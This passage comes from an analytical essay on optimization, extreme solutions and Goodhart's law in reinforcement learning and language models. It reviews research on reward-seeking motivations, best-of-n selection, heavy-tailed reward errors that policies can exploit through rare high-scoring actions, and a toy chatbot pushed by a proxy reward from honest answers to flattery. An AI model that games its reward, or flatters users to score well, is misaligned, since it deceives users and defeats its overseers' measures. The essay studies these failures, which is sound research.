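In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions after they are taken, as in the example above, and don't predict their consequences. This excludes much of reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question thread, reports that the writer gwern argued with Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For instance, a chess program that looks ahead scores the positions its moves could lead to and chooses a move based on those scores.

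Developers can also add a step that compares options when the network doesn't compare them itself. They have a language model write several candidate answers, score each one, and return the best. The table shows the result when the agent with three policies does this without further training.

| Candidates | Helpful | Mediocre | Disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
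| 1,000 | 99.9% | almost 0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | almost 0% | 63% |

The network is the same in every row, so how it chooses doesn't determine how the whole system chooses. But using a million candidates for one answer would take a great deal of compute, and searching over ten almost always improves the system.

Training may also reinforce a habit of comparing options. Suppose a network with a memory plays many short games with two levers. In each game, one lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the better lever changes at random between games. A fixed preference for one lever does no better than chance. The network earns more reward if it keeps track of the results and pulls the lever with the better record, so model-free training can produce a network that compares options by their expected reward.

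More reinforcement learning could plausibly strengthen the habit of working out how a task is scored, because that habit can help on nearly all tasks, while a habit that suits one type of task earns reward only on that type. Language models have also read about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so they don't have to learn the habit from scratch. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. These arguments make reward-seeking plausible but don't establish how common it is, which Højmark and colleagues designed their method to measure.

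Mallen and Shlegeris try to avoid the dispute in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They compare three predictions: that powerful systems will seek reward, that they will have a collection of context-dependent habits, and that they will have nearly arbitrary long-term goals. The justification for each is that such a system would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors. When Mallen and Shlegeris attribute a motivation to a system, they mean only that it helps predict the system's outputs. One of their examples of a motivation is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one.

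On this account, a system can behave in extreme ways without representing a goal. The evolutionary algorithm that turned circuit-board tracks into a radio did all the comparing between candidate circuits, and the circuit it produced had no goals. But the kind of motivation a system has still matters after training, and good training scores can't settle how it will behave in deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, and that the model leaves out how a system's motivations might change as it reflects on them.

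### Whether errors repeat

A network that maximizes the wrong score should tend to go wrong in the same way each time, while a bundle of habits might go wrong differently from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this contrast into a measurement. They put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

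Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table shows the calculation for a question with four options, of which A is correct. It measures error as the average squared distance from the right answer, so each wrong answer counts as 2. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on KL divergence, but found the same pattern with squared distance.

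| 30 answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 A, 15 B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 15 A, 5 each of B, C and D | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 27 A, 3 B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks, and questions about topics such as being shut down. In general, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty could explain this, since models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent.

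*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a long argument may be able to justify more of the answer choices than a short one can. That would be a fact about the questions rather than the models, and the split at the median doesn't rule it out.

The results for model size are weaker. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend is noisy. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objected on LessWrong that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. A member of the team agreed that parts of the writing had overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues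 describe the relationship between intelligence and error consistency as inconsistent.

Part of any rise in error-incoherence with model size could also come from how the measure is calculated. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time it gets a question wrong, its error-incoherence on that question equals its share of right answers, as the second and fourth rows of the table show, so the measure rises as the model improves.

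Hägele and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the vertex picture. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer that moved step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. In larger networks, bias fell much faster than variance, which they interpret as the networks learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. But the bottom of a bowl is an interior point, so the experiment tests how well networks optimize without testing whether optimizing takes them to a vertex.

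To explain their results, Hägele and colleagues argue that systems that optimize a fixed score make up a vanishingly small part of all possible *dynamical systems* (systems that change over time according to a rule), so turning a network into an optimizer should take considerable effort. This is a counting argument, like the one Belrose and Pope criticized, but it supports the opposite side. RobertM replies, in a post he had Claude Opus 4.5 write, that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, and training still finds them.

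A more basic difficulty for the vertex picture is that the measure doesn't show whether any single answer is extreme. When ale and beer earned the same profit, the brewer's best plans included the corners (12, 28) and (26, 14). Suppose a solver picks one of them at random each time, and the brewer wanted 19 barrels of ale and 21 of beer. The solver's average plan is (19, 21), so its bias is zero and its error-incoherence is 100 percent, although it chose a corner every time.

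Hägele and colleagues also averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group's size while the bias stayed the same. In the third row of the table, averaging 32 answers would cut the error-incoherence from 67 percent to about 6 percent. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

They also believe that the scores in their tasks were close to what people wanted, whereas the vertex picture is about scores that leave out something people want. When an objective is poorly specified, they worry that as models improve, they will vary less and learn the objective better, so most of the remaining error will be in the objective itself. The study is therefore evidence that networks in 2025 were unreliable optimizers on long tasks. The researchers expect the vertex picture's central problem to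 matter more as networks become more reliable.

### Keeping a quantity near a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested directly for extreme behavior in two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did simple text-based control tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps. At each step the model received the current levels, the full history and a separate reward for each goal, and replied with whole numbers.

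Both models could usually keep a single quantity near a target. With two independent quantities, A and B, they often kept both near their targets for a while, but in some runs they then let one grow without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept A close to its target while B grew. Each unit consumed earned 1 point, but at every step, a quantity more than 10 units from its target incurred a penalty of 10 points per unit of deviation. The penalties in the table are calculated from this formula.

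| Step | B consumed | B above target | Points for consuming B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 | 20 | 3,270 |
| 45 | 80 | 955 | 80 | 9,550 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 | 325 | 109,840 |

The model was not maximizing the rewards it saw, although its behavior looks like that of a runaway maximizer. A solver maximizing the sum of those rewards would have stopped consuming B by step 10. The model does not seem to have been maximizing consumption alone either. The simulation set no limit on consumption, so a system doing that could have requested a million units at the first step. Instead, from step 31 the model mostly raised its request by five at a time, as if it were continuing a number pattern.

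In another task, the model could split at most 10 units per step between two goals. The reward for each goal followed the logarithm of its running total, and an extra penalty discouraged imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku started one run with fairly even splits, moved through (7, 3), (8, 2) and (9, 1), and gave everything to the first goal from step 11. Under the paper's formulas, the run earned about 254 points from the logarithms and lost roughly 21,400 to the penalty. An even final balance would have earned about 337 from the logarithms. In one run, GPT-4o mini shifted toward the second goal instead, from (5, 5) to (0, 10), even with a hint in its instructions that balancing was beneficial.

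Both runs ended at a corner of the possible divisions, even though the score was concave and rewarded balance. They got there largely by shifting one unit at a time until they reached the limit. A solver would have compared the corner with an even split and rejected the corner.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may imitate their own recent actions, or they may fall back on maximizing when unsure. Developers who add up separate scores during training may also teach models to favor "corner solutions", in which case concave scores might teach balance. But if both goals have equal weight in a linear score, every division of 10 units earns the same total, so moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) gains nothing. This third explanation therefore requires unequal weights that favor the first goal in Claude's run and the second in GPT-4o mini's.

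Self-imitation could also explain a failure in the opposite direction. In a task about harvesting potatoes that grow back, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation. By the end of the run, the stock was at its maximum of 20. The model could have taken 5 potatoes at every step without reducing the stock, but it took an average of 3.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred, and they chose the runs they describe in detail to illustrate failures. Some other runs went well from start to finish. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The runs do show that a language model can end up at an extreme even when its instructions, its rewards and its own earlier behavior all favor moderation.

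Pihlakas and Kuriakose insist that these failures are structured and not mere incoherence, which seems to contradict Hägele and colleagues. But the failures began at different steps, and sometimes on different goals, so averages across runs obscured the pattern and they had to read the logs by hand. A model can go to an extreme in a single run and still look inconsistent over many, like the solver that alternates between two corners.

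## Whether a solution on the boundary is unusual or harmful

The theorems about corners and boundaries concern where the best option lies in a set of options. That position is weak evidence that the option will be strange or that it will harm people, which are the two concerns in the warning about AI.

### Most of a cube is near its surface

Suppose d variables describe an option and each can take any value from 0 to 1. The options then fill a d-dimensional cube. An option picked at random lies within 0.05 of a side unless every variable is between 0.05 and 0.95. Each variable falls in that range with probability 0.9, so the share of options near a side is 1 − 0.9^d. An option is near a vertex only if all d variables are within 0.05 of 0 or 1, which has probability 0.1^d.

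| Variables | Near at least one side | Variables near a limit, on average | Near a vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.2 | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1 | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 99.5% | 5 | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |

With 50 variables, an option well away from every side would be unusual. A vertex is still very unusual, because it fixes all 50 variables, while a side fixes only one. Soares's reworded sentence, that the best solution tends to be on a vertex, edge or hyperface, therefore covers both the very strong claim that the solution is at a vertex and the much weaker claim that it is on a side, which is nearly true of almost every option.

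The calculation assumes that options are spread evenly through the cube, but real behavior isn't. If each of the 50 variables comes near a limit only one time in a thousand, about 5 percent of options are near a side, so being there is unusual. In other cases, people's normal choices are at the limits. A supermarket may sell 30,000 products, and a shopper who fills an ordinary basket with 30 of them has set the other 29,970 quantities to zero, the lowest possible value.

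### Good plans on the boundary and bad ones inside

The brewer's best plan is on the boundary, and so are most plans that a competent brewer might choose, because a production plan is in the interior only if it wastes resources. A plan on the boundary hurts someone only if the leftovers mattered to them, as they did to the hens.

A harmful choice can also be in the middle of its range. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulate a program that recommends content to a user and adjusts it after each reply, by an amount that depends on a number called the step size. The designers' measure of user satisfaction underestimates how quickly the content changes the user's tastes. Among 100,000 randomly drawn step sizes, the best for the user was 0.31, with a true score of 56,539. The step size that scored best on the designers' measure was 0.19,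 with a true score of 986. Neither step size is near an end of the range, and 0.19 is an ordinary draw, a little over half a standard deviation below the middle of the sampling distribution on a logarithmic scale. In this toy example, a designer who checked whether the chosen setting was extreme would have found nothing wrong.

Whether a point is extreme can also depend on which variables describe it. A car can travel at any speed from 0 to 100 kilometers an hour. If speed is the only variable, the extreme points are 0 and 100. If the same car is also described by its braking distance, which grows roughly with the square of speed, the possible pairs form a curve. The curve bends the same way throughout, so no point on it is a mixture of two others, and every point is extreme, including the one for 50 kilometers an hour.

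Being on the boundary isn't a reliable sign that a solution is unusual or harmful, because it depends on which variables describe the options. A 5-by-5 field is in the middle of the farmer's options if the variables are the two sides, each from 0 to 10. If they are fence length and area, the same field is on the boundary, because 20 units of fence can't enclose more than 25 units of area. So a claim that an AI system will choose an extreme option is incomplete without a list of variables, and there is often no natural list.

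### Measuring how rare an option is

Rarity under ordinary behavior doesn't depend on which variables describe an option. Measuring it requires a base policy, and the less probable an option is under that policy, the more unusual it is.

The simplest way to get rare options on purpose is *best-of-n* selection, which means having a language model write n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The winner comes from roughly the top 1/n of answers. With n = 1,000, its average position is the 99.9th percentile. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores, so their size makes no difference.

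The KL divergence from the base policy follows from this. Let u be an answer's percentile, as a number from 0 to 1. For that answer to win, the other n − 1 must all rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

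For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 *nats* (the unit used with natural logarithms), and for n = 1,000,000 it is only 12.8. The formula does not depend on convexity, vertices or the number of variables.

Researchers long treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. For example, if a model chooses between two replies with equal probability, selection can shift it by at most the 0.69 nats calculated earlier, however many samples there are. The formula is a good approximation when each answer is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include a repeat, as is usually the case for answers a few paragraphs long.

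A rare answer can be a good one. A correct proof of a hard theorem is rare, for example, and the purpose of selection is to find such answers. Whether selecting rare answers is harmful depends on how the score and the true objective are related among them.

### Noise, and places the measure was never tried

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this relation can fail. In the *regressional* case, the measure is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. Suppose true quality and noise each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2. That is half its score but still far above average, and an answer that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. Every inexact measure has this effect, which on its own makes answers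 worse than their scores suggest but not harmful.

In the *extremal* case, the situations in which the measure is very high differ from those in which anyone checked it. A formula may fit well over the observed range only because the terms it leaves out are small there. Dantzig's score for menus can be read this way. Among meals that people actually eat, salt varies too little to matter much, so a score without salt does reasonably well, and at 200 bouillon cubes it doesn't. Or the relation itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built to measure and the reading comes out too low. (Manheim and Garrabrant's other two categories involve someone intervening in the system, or other people gaming the measure.)

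The extremal case is the closest of these to the picture of a solution at a vertex, but "extreme" here describes the value of the measure. The options that achieve that value may lie anywhere in the set.

### When errors have heavy tails

Even plain noise can ruin selection if very large errors are common enough. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and a *light tail* otherwise. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) model the score as true value plus an independent error. They show that what happens to the true value as the required score rises depends greatly on whether tails are heavy or light.

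Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are good. A good answer is worth 1 point and a bad one 0, and an answer's score is that value plus a random error. In the light-tailed case, the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x²). In the heavy-tailed case, that probability is 1/(1 + x)³.

| Answers kept, by score | Share good, light-tailed errors | Share good, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% |
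| Top 21% | 40% | 47% |
| Top 10% | 57% | 36% |
| Top 1% | 87% | 18% |
| Top 0.1% | 96% | 13% |
| Top 0.0001% | 99.6% | 10.3% |

A bad answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, and a good one needs an error of 9. With light tails, the error of 9 is about 180 million times as likely as the error of 10, so almost every answer that scores 10 is good. With heavy tails, it is only 1.33 times as likely, so a score of 10 is only weak evidence that an answer is good.

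Someone who looked only at the top fifth of answers would have preferred the heavy-tailed score. Selecting more strictly than that makes the results worse, until they are about as good as answers picked at random. Thomas and Kwa call this *catastrophic* Goodhart, which is a strong term for selection that brings no improvement. As long as the error is independent of the true value, selecting by score can't push the average below its starting point.

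Gui and colleagues prove that when true rewards are bounded and errors are independent, normally distributed errors let best-of-n approach the highest possible reward. Errors with an exactly exponential tail are the borderline case between the two versions, and the true reward levels off partway. Heavy tails bring it back to the average, but this can take a very large n to become visible. In their simulations with up to 512 samples, the true reward began to fall under the heavier tails they tried but kept rising under one that was only slightly heavy. Best-of-n selection depends almost entirely on the top 1/n of the distribution, so a test with 512 samples reveals little about what would happen with a million.

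Selecting too strictly on a measure can do harm even when the measure correlates highly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal that lies between 0 and 1 and a measure whose error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. They find that harm can begin when the fraction selected falls below roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. This threshold is about the top half at ρ = 0.9 and the top 14 percent at ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normal, a correlation of 0.99 would, by their rule of thumb, keep the measure useful down to about the top 2 in 100 billion.

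These thresholds depend on the goal being bounded. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that problems start much later when the goal also has a power-law tail, and that if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest scores. Heavy-tailed scores are therefore not a problem in themselves. The risk depends on whether the highest scores come mostly from value or mostly from error.

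One remedy is to use several judges. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post suggested averaging independent evaluations to smooth out heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that an average stays as heavy-tailed as its worst component, and recommend more robust ways of combining measures. Taking the median is one such method. In the heavy-tailed example, a single error exceeds 9 once in 1,000 times. The median of three independent errors exceeds 9 only about three times in a million, but the errors aren't independent if the judges share a blind spot.

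### When bad answers are harder to score

The independence assumption matters more than the tails. Thomas and Kwa doubt that it holds, because ambitious or complicated plans are more likely to have large effects and are harder to evaluate. If errors vary more for bad options than for good ones, most of the options with very high scores are bad, and choosing by score can do worse than choosing at random.

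El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting for high scores on a measure can make the goal worse without limit. In their construction, the measure's error has a mean of zero and the same small variance at every level of the goal, so the measure looks unbiased and accurate throughout. Only the weight of the error's tail differs, and it is heaviest where the goal is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal falls toward minus infinity.

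Light tails don't prevent this either. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores in each group follow a normal distribution. Right answers score higher on average, but wrong ones vary more. A few samples help, because the averages dominate. With enough samples the wildest wrong answer beats the best right one, at roughly

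n = exp( gap² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ),

where the gap is the difference between the average scores and each σ is a standard deviation. Take a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, the turn comes at about 260 samples. If it is 1.2, it comes at about 270,000. A developer would have to measure both quantities very accurately to know which applied.

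This pattern is common in practice. Yano and colleagues used six *reward models*, which are networks trained to score answers as people would, to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance.

Gui and colleagues found fewer problems when selecting less strongly for high scores. They used public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was better than average. The other six were all in code generation, where the highest-scoring programs were less likely to be correct than a random one. Thirty-two answers are too few to measure the top 1 in 1,000, so the two results are compatible.

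It is hard to recognize a bad tail without knowing the right answers. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose estimating the tail of the scores for each prompt, then picking the top score when the tail is light and choosing more cautiously when it is heavy. Gui and colleagues couldn't test that method, but they tried using the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit on n would help, and the predictions were worse than guessing. Comparing scores with known right answers worked very well, as did an ordinary check of how often a model ranks right answers above wrong ones.

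### What a KL penalty can't stop

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a training penalty for moving away from the base policy can fail completely when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average score above the target, though its true value may be no better than the base policy's.

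A policy can raise its average score by very rarely taking an action whose score has a huge error. Suppose a policy behaves like its base, except that it raises the chance of an error larger than t to 10/t. For any large t, this adds about 10 points or more to the average score. The table gives the KL divergence for the same two kinds of error as before.

| Error threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
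|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10,000,000 |

With a heavy tail, a larger error is less rare than its size would suggest, so the penalty shrinks as the cheating becomes more spectacular. The last policy gives the same answers as its base 99,999 times in 100,000, which is why its true value hardly changes. (That is little comfort if the remaining answer does serious damage.)

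Kwa and colleagues note that such policies exist but training may not find them, and that a bounded score rules them out. Bounding creates a different problem when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. If a trading program's rewards are clipped, losing the whole fund is penalized no more than losing slightly more than the limit. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is itself light-tailed but unbounded, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

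Their tests on two open reward models found roughly normally distributed scores, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for strings that would get abnormally high scores. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would have required about 13 nats for a gain of only about 0.02 points. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that common open reward models still often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, so its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially.

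Developers have nevertheless seen true quality fall under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this is likely because error and value are not independent. Scores built from profits, clicks or other real-world quantities could also have much heavier tails than scores from a network trained to imitate human ratings.

### Which omitted variables change

If an omitted variable is statistically independent of the score, it has the same distribution in the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates as in an ordinary answer. Suppose a program picks the code that passes the most tests, and whether the comments use British or American spelling has no effect on passing. The chosen code will use each spelling about as often as unselected code does. The vertex picture can suggest otherwise, because a simplex solver that breaks a tie puts even irrelevant variables at a limit.

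Selecting for a high score shifts other variables, on average, in proportion to their correlation with the score, at least when everything is normally distributed. The best of 1,000 scores is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing it lowers an omitted variable that has a correlation of −0.1 with the score by an average of about a third of a standard deviation, and one that has a correlation of −0.5 by 1.6 standard deviations.

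Selection can't move many unrelated variables far at once. Suppose 50 variables vary normally and independently under the base policy. Moving the average of one by m standard deviations takes at least m²/2 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-n with a thousand samples gives 5.9 nats, enough to move one variable by 3.4 standard deviations or all 50 by about half of one. Moving all 50 by three standard deviations would take 225 nats, or about 10⁹⁸ samples. A solver or planner that builds its options directly isn't limited in this way. Thomas and Kwa also note that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same improvement in score.

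The probability of a disaster is also limited. If the base policy does something with probability p, the best of n samples does it with probability at most n × p, because at least one sample has to contain it. With a thousand samples, a one-in-a-billion action is selected at most one time in a million. But a shortcut that the base policy takes once in 500 answers appears in about 86 percent of batches of a thousand, and if it gets the top score, it is selected every time it appears.

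So an omitted variable is most at risk when ordinary answers sometimes raise their score by sacrificing it. Some of these variables use up resources that could raise the score, as the hens' corn did. Others help people evaluate the answer. If a rater scores reports by how convincing they are, a report that hides its weak points will score higher than one that admits them, so candor falls even though it uses up no such resources. Variables like Dantzig's salt are the hardest to anticipate, because they ordinarily vary so little that nobody has a reason to measure them.

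## What the best-scoring policy looks like in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward and a finite number of situations and actions is a linear program, so the vertex theorem applies exactly. But the theorem places a *policy* at a corner, and that policy need not do anything unusual.

### From action probabilities to frequencies

Suppose an agent makes one decision and has three possible actions. Its policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, and all such policies form a triangle. At each corner the agent always takes one particular action, and inside the triangle it sometimes takes each of the three. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so at least one corner is optimal. If two actions tie for the highest reward, every policy on the side between their corners is optimal.

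With several decisions in a row, expected reward is no longer linear in the action probabilities. Suppose a robot enters a room with probability p and, once inside, presses a button with probability q. It earns 1 point if it presses the button, so its expected reward is p × q. The robot earns 1 if it always does both and 0 if it never does either, but the policy halfway between them, with p and q both ½, has an expected reward of only ¼.

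The reward is linear again if we describe the policy by how often each outcome occurs. The robot stays outside with frequency 1 − p, enters and presses with frequency pq, and enters without pressing with frequency p(1 − q). These frequencies add up to 1, so their possible values form a triangle again, and the reward is pq, the frequency of entering and pressing.

The same change of variables works for any *Markov decision process*, a problem in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and action. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a linear program. Let η(s, a) be how often the agent takes action a in state s, counting later steps less by a factor γ per step. The program is to maximize the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a), where R is the reward, subject to η(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s′,

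total frequency of s′ = chance of starting in s′ + γ × frequency of arriving in s′.

Under the last condition, the agent can act in a state only as often as it reaches that state. All the constraints are linear, so the possible frequencies form a polytope.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that every policy's frequencies are a mixture of those of *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in a given state. To find the mixture, we can start with a policy that randomizes and pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first one sometimes takes. We then subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's frequencies that leaves no frequency negative, which brings some action's frequency to zero. What remains, rescaled, belongs to a policy that randomizes less, and repeating the step eventually leaves a deterministic one. For example, the robot's policy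 with p and q both ½ is a mixture of staying outside (half), pressing (a quarter) and entering without pressing (a quarter). Since a mixture can't score higher than its best part, some deterministic policy is optimal.

The converse matters more for the vertex picture. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the deterministic policies make up *all* the vertices, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for long-run averages. (Some policies share a vertex, as *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) explains. If the robot never enters the room, it makes no difference what it would have done with the button.)

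An agent with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million (4¹⁰) deterministic policies. The best, the worst, and the one that does nothing in every state are all at vertices. A chatbot set by its developer to always pick the most probable next word is also at a vertex, even without any training on rewards. As with the investor's yes-or-no choices, being at a vertex is not evidence that a policy is strange or dangerous.

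### Why a proxy first helps and then hurts

The geometry helps explain when a proxy fails. Karwowski and colleagues compare a proxy reward with the true reward, both as linear scores on the same polytope, and follow the path that raises the proxy fastest.

Suppose a chatbot can refuse a request, answer honestly or flatter the user. The proxy scores these responses 0, 2 and 3, but their true values are 0, 3 and 2. The chatbot starts by choosing at random.

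| Point on the path | Refuse | Honest | Flatter | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Reaches a side | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| Reaches a corner | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first the path runs straight through the interior of the triangle. The directions of the proxy and the true reward are about 38 degrees apart, and any angle below 90 degrees guarantees that this first stretch raises the true reward. Once the chatbot has stopped refusing, the path can't continue in that direction. It turns along the side of the triangle, where the only way to raise the proxy is to replace honesty with flattery.

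Both rewards are linear, so true reward changes at a constant rate along any straight stretch of the path. If it rises and then falls, the path must have turned. Karwowski and colleagues show that true reward can start to fall at a boundary only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the direction pointing straight out through that boundary. In the example, those angles are 38 and 19 degrees. Each turn widens the angle between the path and the direction in which the proxy increases fastest, so a fall becomes more likely as optimization continues.

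To see how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward, researchers generated small problems of several kinds, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and drew pairs of rewards at random. They then varied how strongly the agent optimized each proxy. True reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. More distant proxies led to larger drops, while the number of states made no significant difference. Small drops were much more common than large ones. The 19.3 percent depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real designers' proxies fail. But it shows that reaching the proxy's best vertex is often harmless, even when the proxy is wrong.

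The proposed remedy is to stop early. The designers first supply an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. The agent then compares the proxy reward it gains per unit of distance with the rate it would gain if no boundaries were in the way, and stops when the ratio falls below sin θ. In the chatbot example, this ratio is 1 on the first stretch and 0.33 on the second. With a limit of 38 degrees, whose sine is 0.62, the chatbot stops at the side, where the true reward is the highest on its path. If the designers overrate their proxy and set the limit at 10 degrees (sine 0.17), the chatbot continues until it reaches flattery.

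With a correct limit, the rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of problem. The rule stops when continuing could lower any possible true reward within the limit, even though continuing usually would not lower the actual one. If the chatbot's proxy had been perfect, stopping at the side would have lost 0.4 points with no benefit. In the random networks, the median loss was only about 0.1 percent, so a minority of cases with large losses raised the average.

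### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers who train language models often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, so that the model maximizes expected reward − β × KL divergence. The penalty is curved, and the combined score is strictly concave. It has a single best policy, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

π(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

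where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the solution from Marklund and colleagues' model of limited optimization, with β equal to 1/λ. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as updating a belief on evidence. The base policy is the prior, and at β = 1 a reward of 2 counts as evidence that multiplies an answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, relative to an answer with no reward.

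The formula gives an answer zero probability only if the base policy did, so the best policy is inside the triangle. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the policy can't collapse to a deterministic one. That is true, but the policy can still be nearly deterministic. Suppose the base policy gives three answers with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The last column shows the policy's *entropy*, the average of −ln(probability), which is 0 for a deterministic policy and 1.10 for an even choice among three answers.

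| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 1.94 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.00002% | 0.04% | 99.96% | 2.00 | 0.004 |

At β = 0.1 the policy is still technically inside the triangle, but it almost always gives the answer that used to be the rarest. Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so a β of 0.1 with these rewards gives the same policy as a β of 1 with rewards of 0, 10 and 20. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove more generally that for groups of similar answers, a large enough ratio brings the best group's probability as close to 1 as we want. In the table, the best answer reaches 99 percent probability at a β of about 0.15.

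The penalty therefore replaces the question of whether the optimum is at a corner with the question of how near it is, and the developer's choice of β largely settles that. (Errors with heavy tails can defeat the penalty in a different way, as Kwa and colleagues proved.)

The policy's entropy also rises before it falls. The base policy was close to the corner of the triangle where the chatbot always gives the worthless answer, and mild optimization moved it toward the middle, so a model can be less predictable after training on rewards than before.

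### Limits that make randomizing optimal

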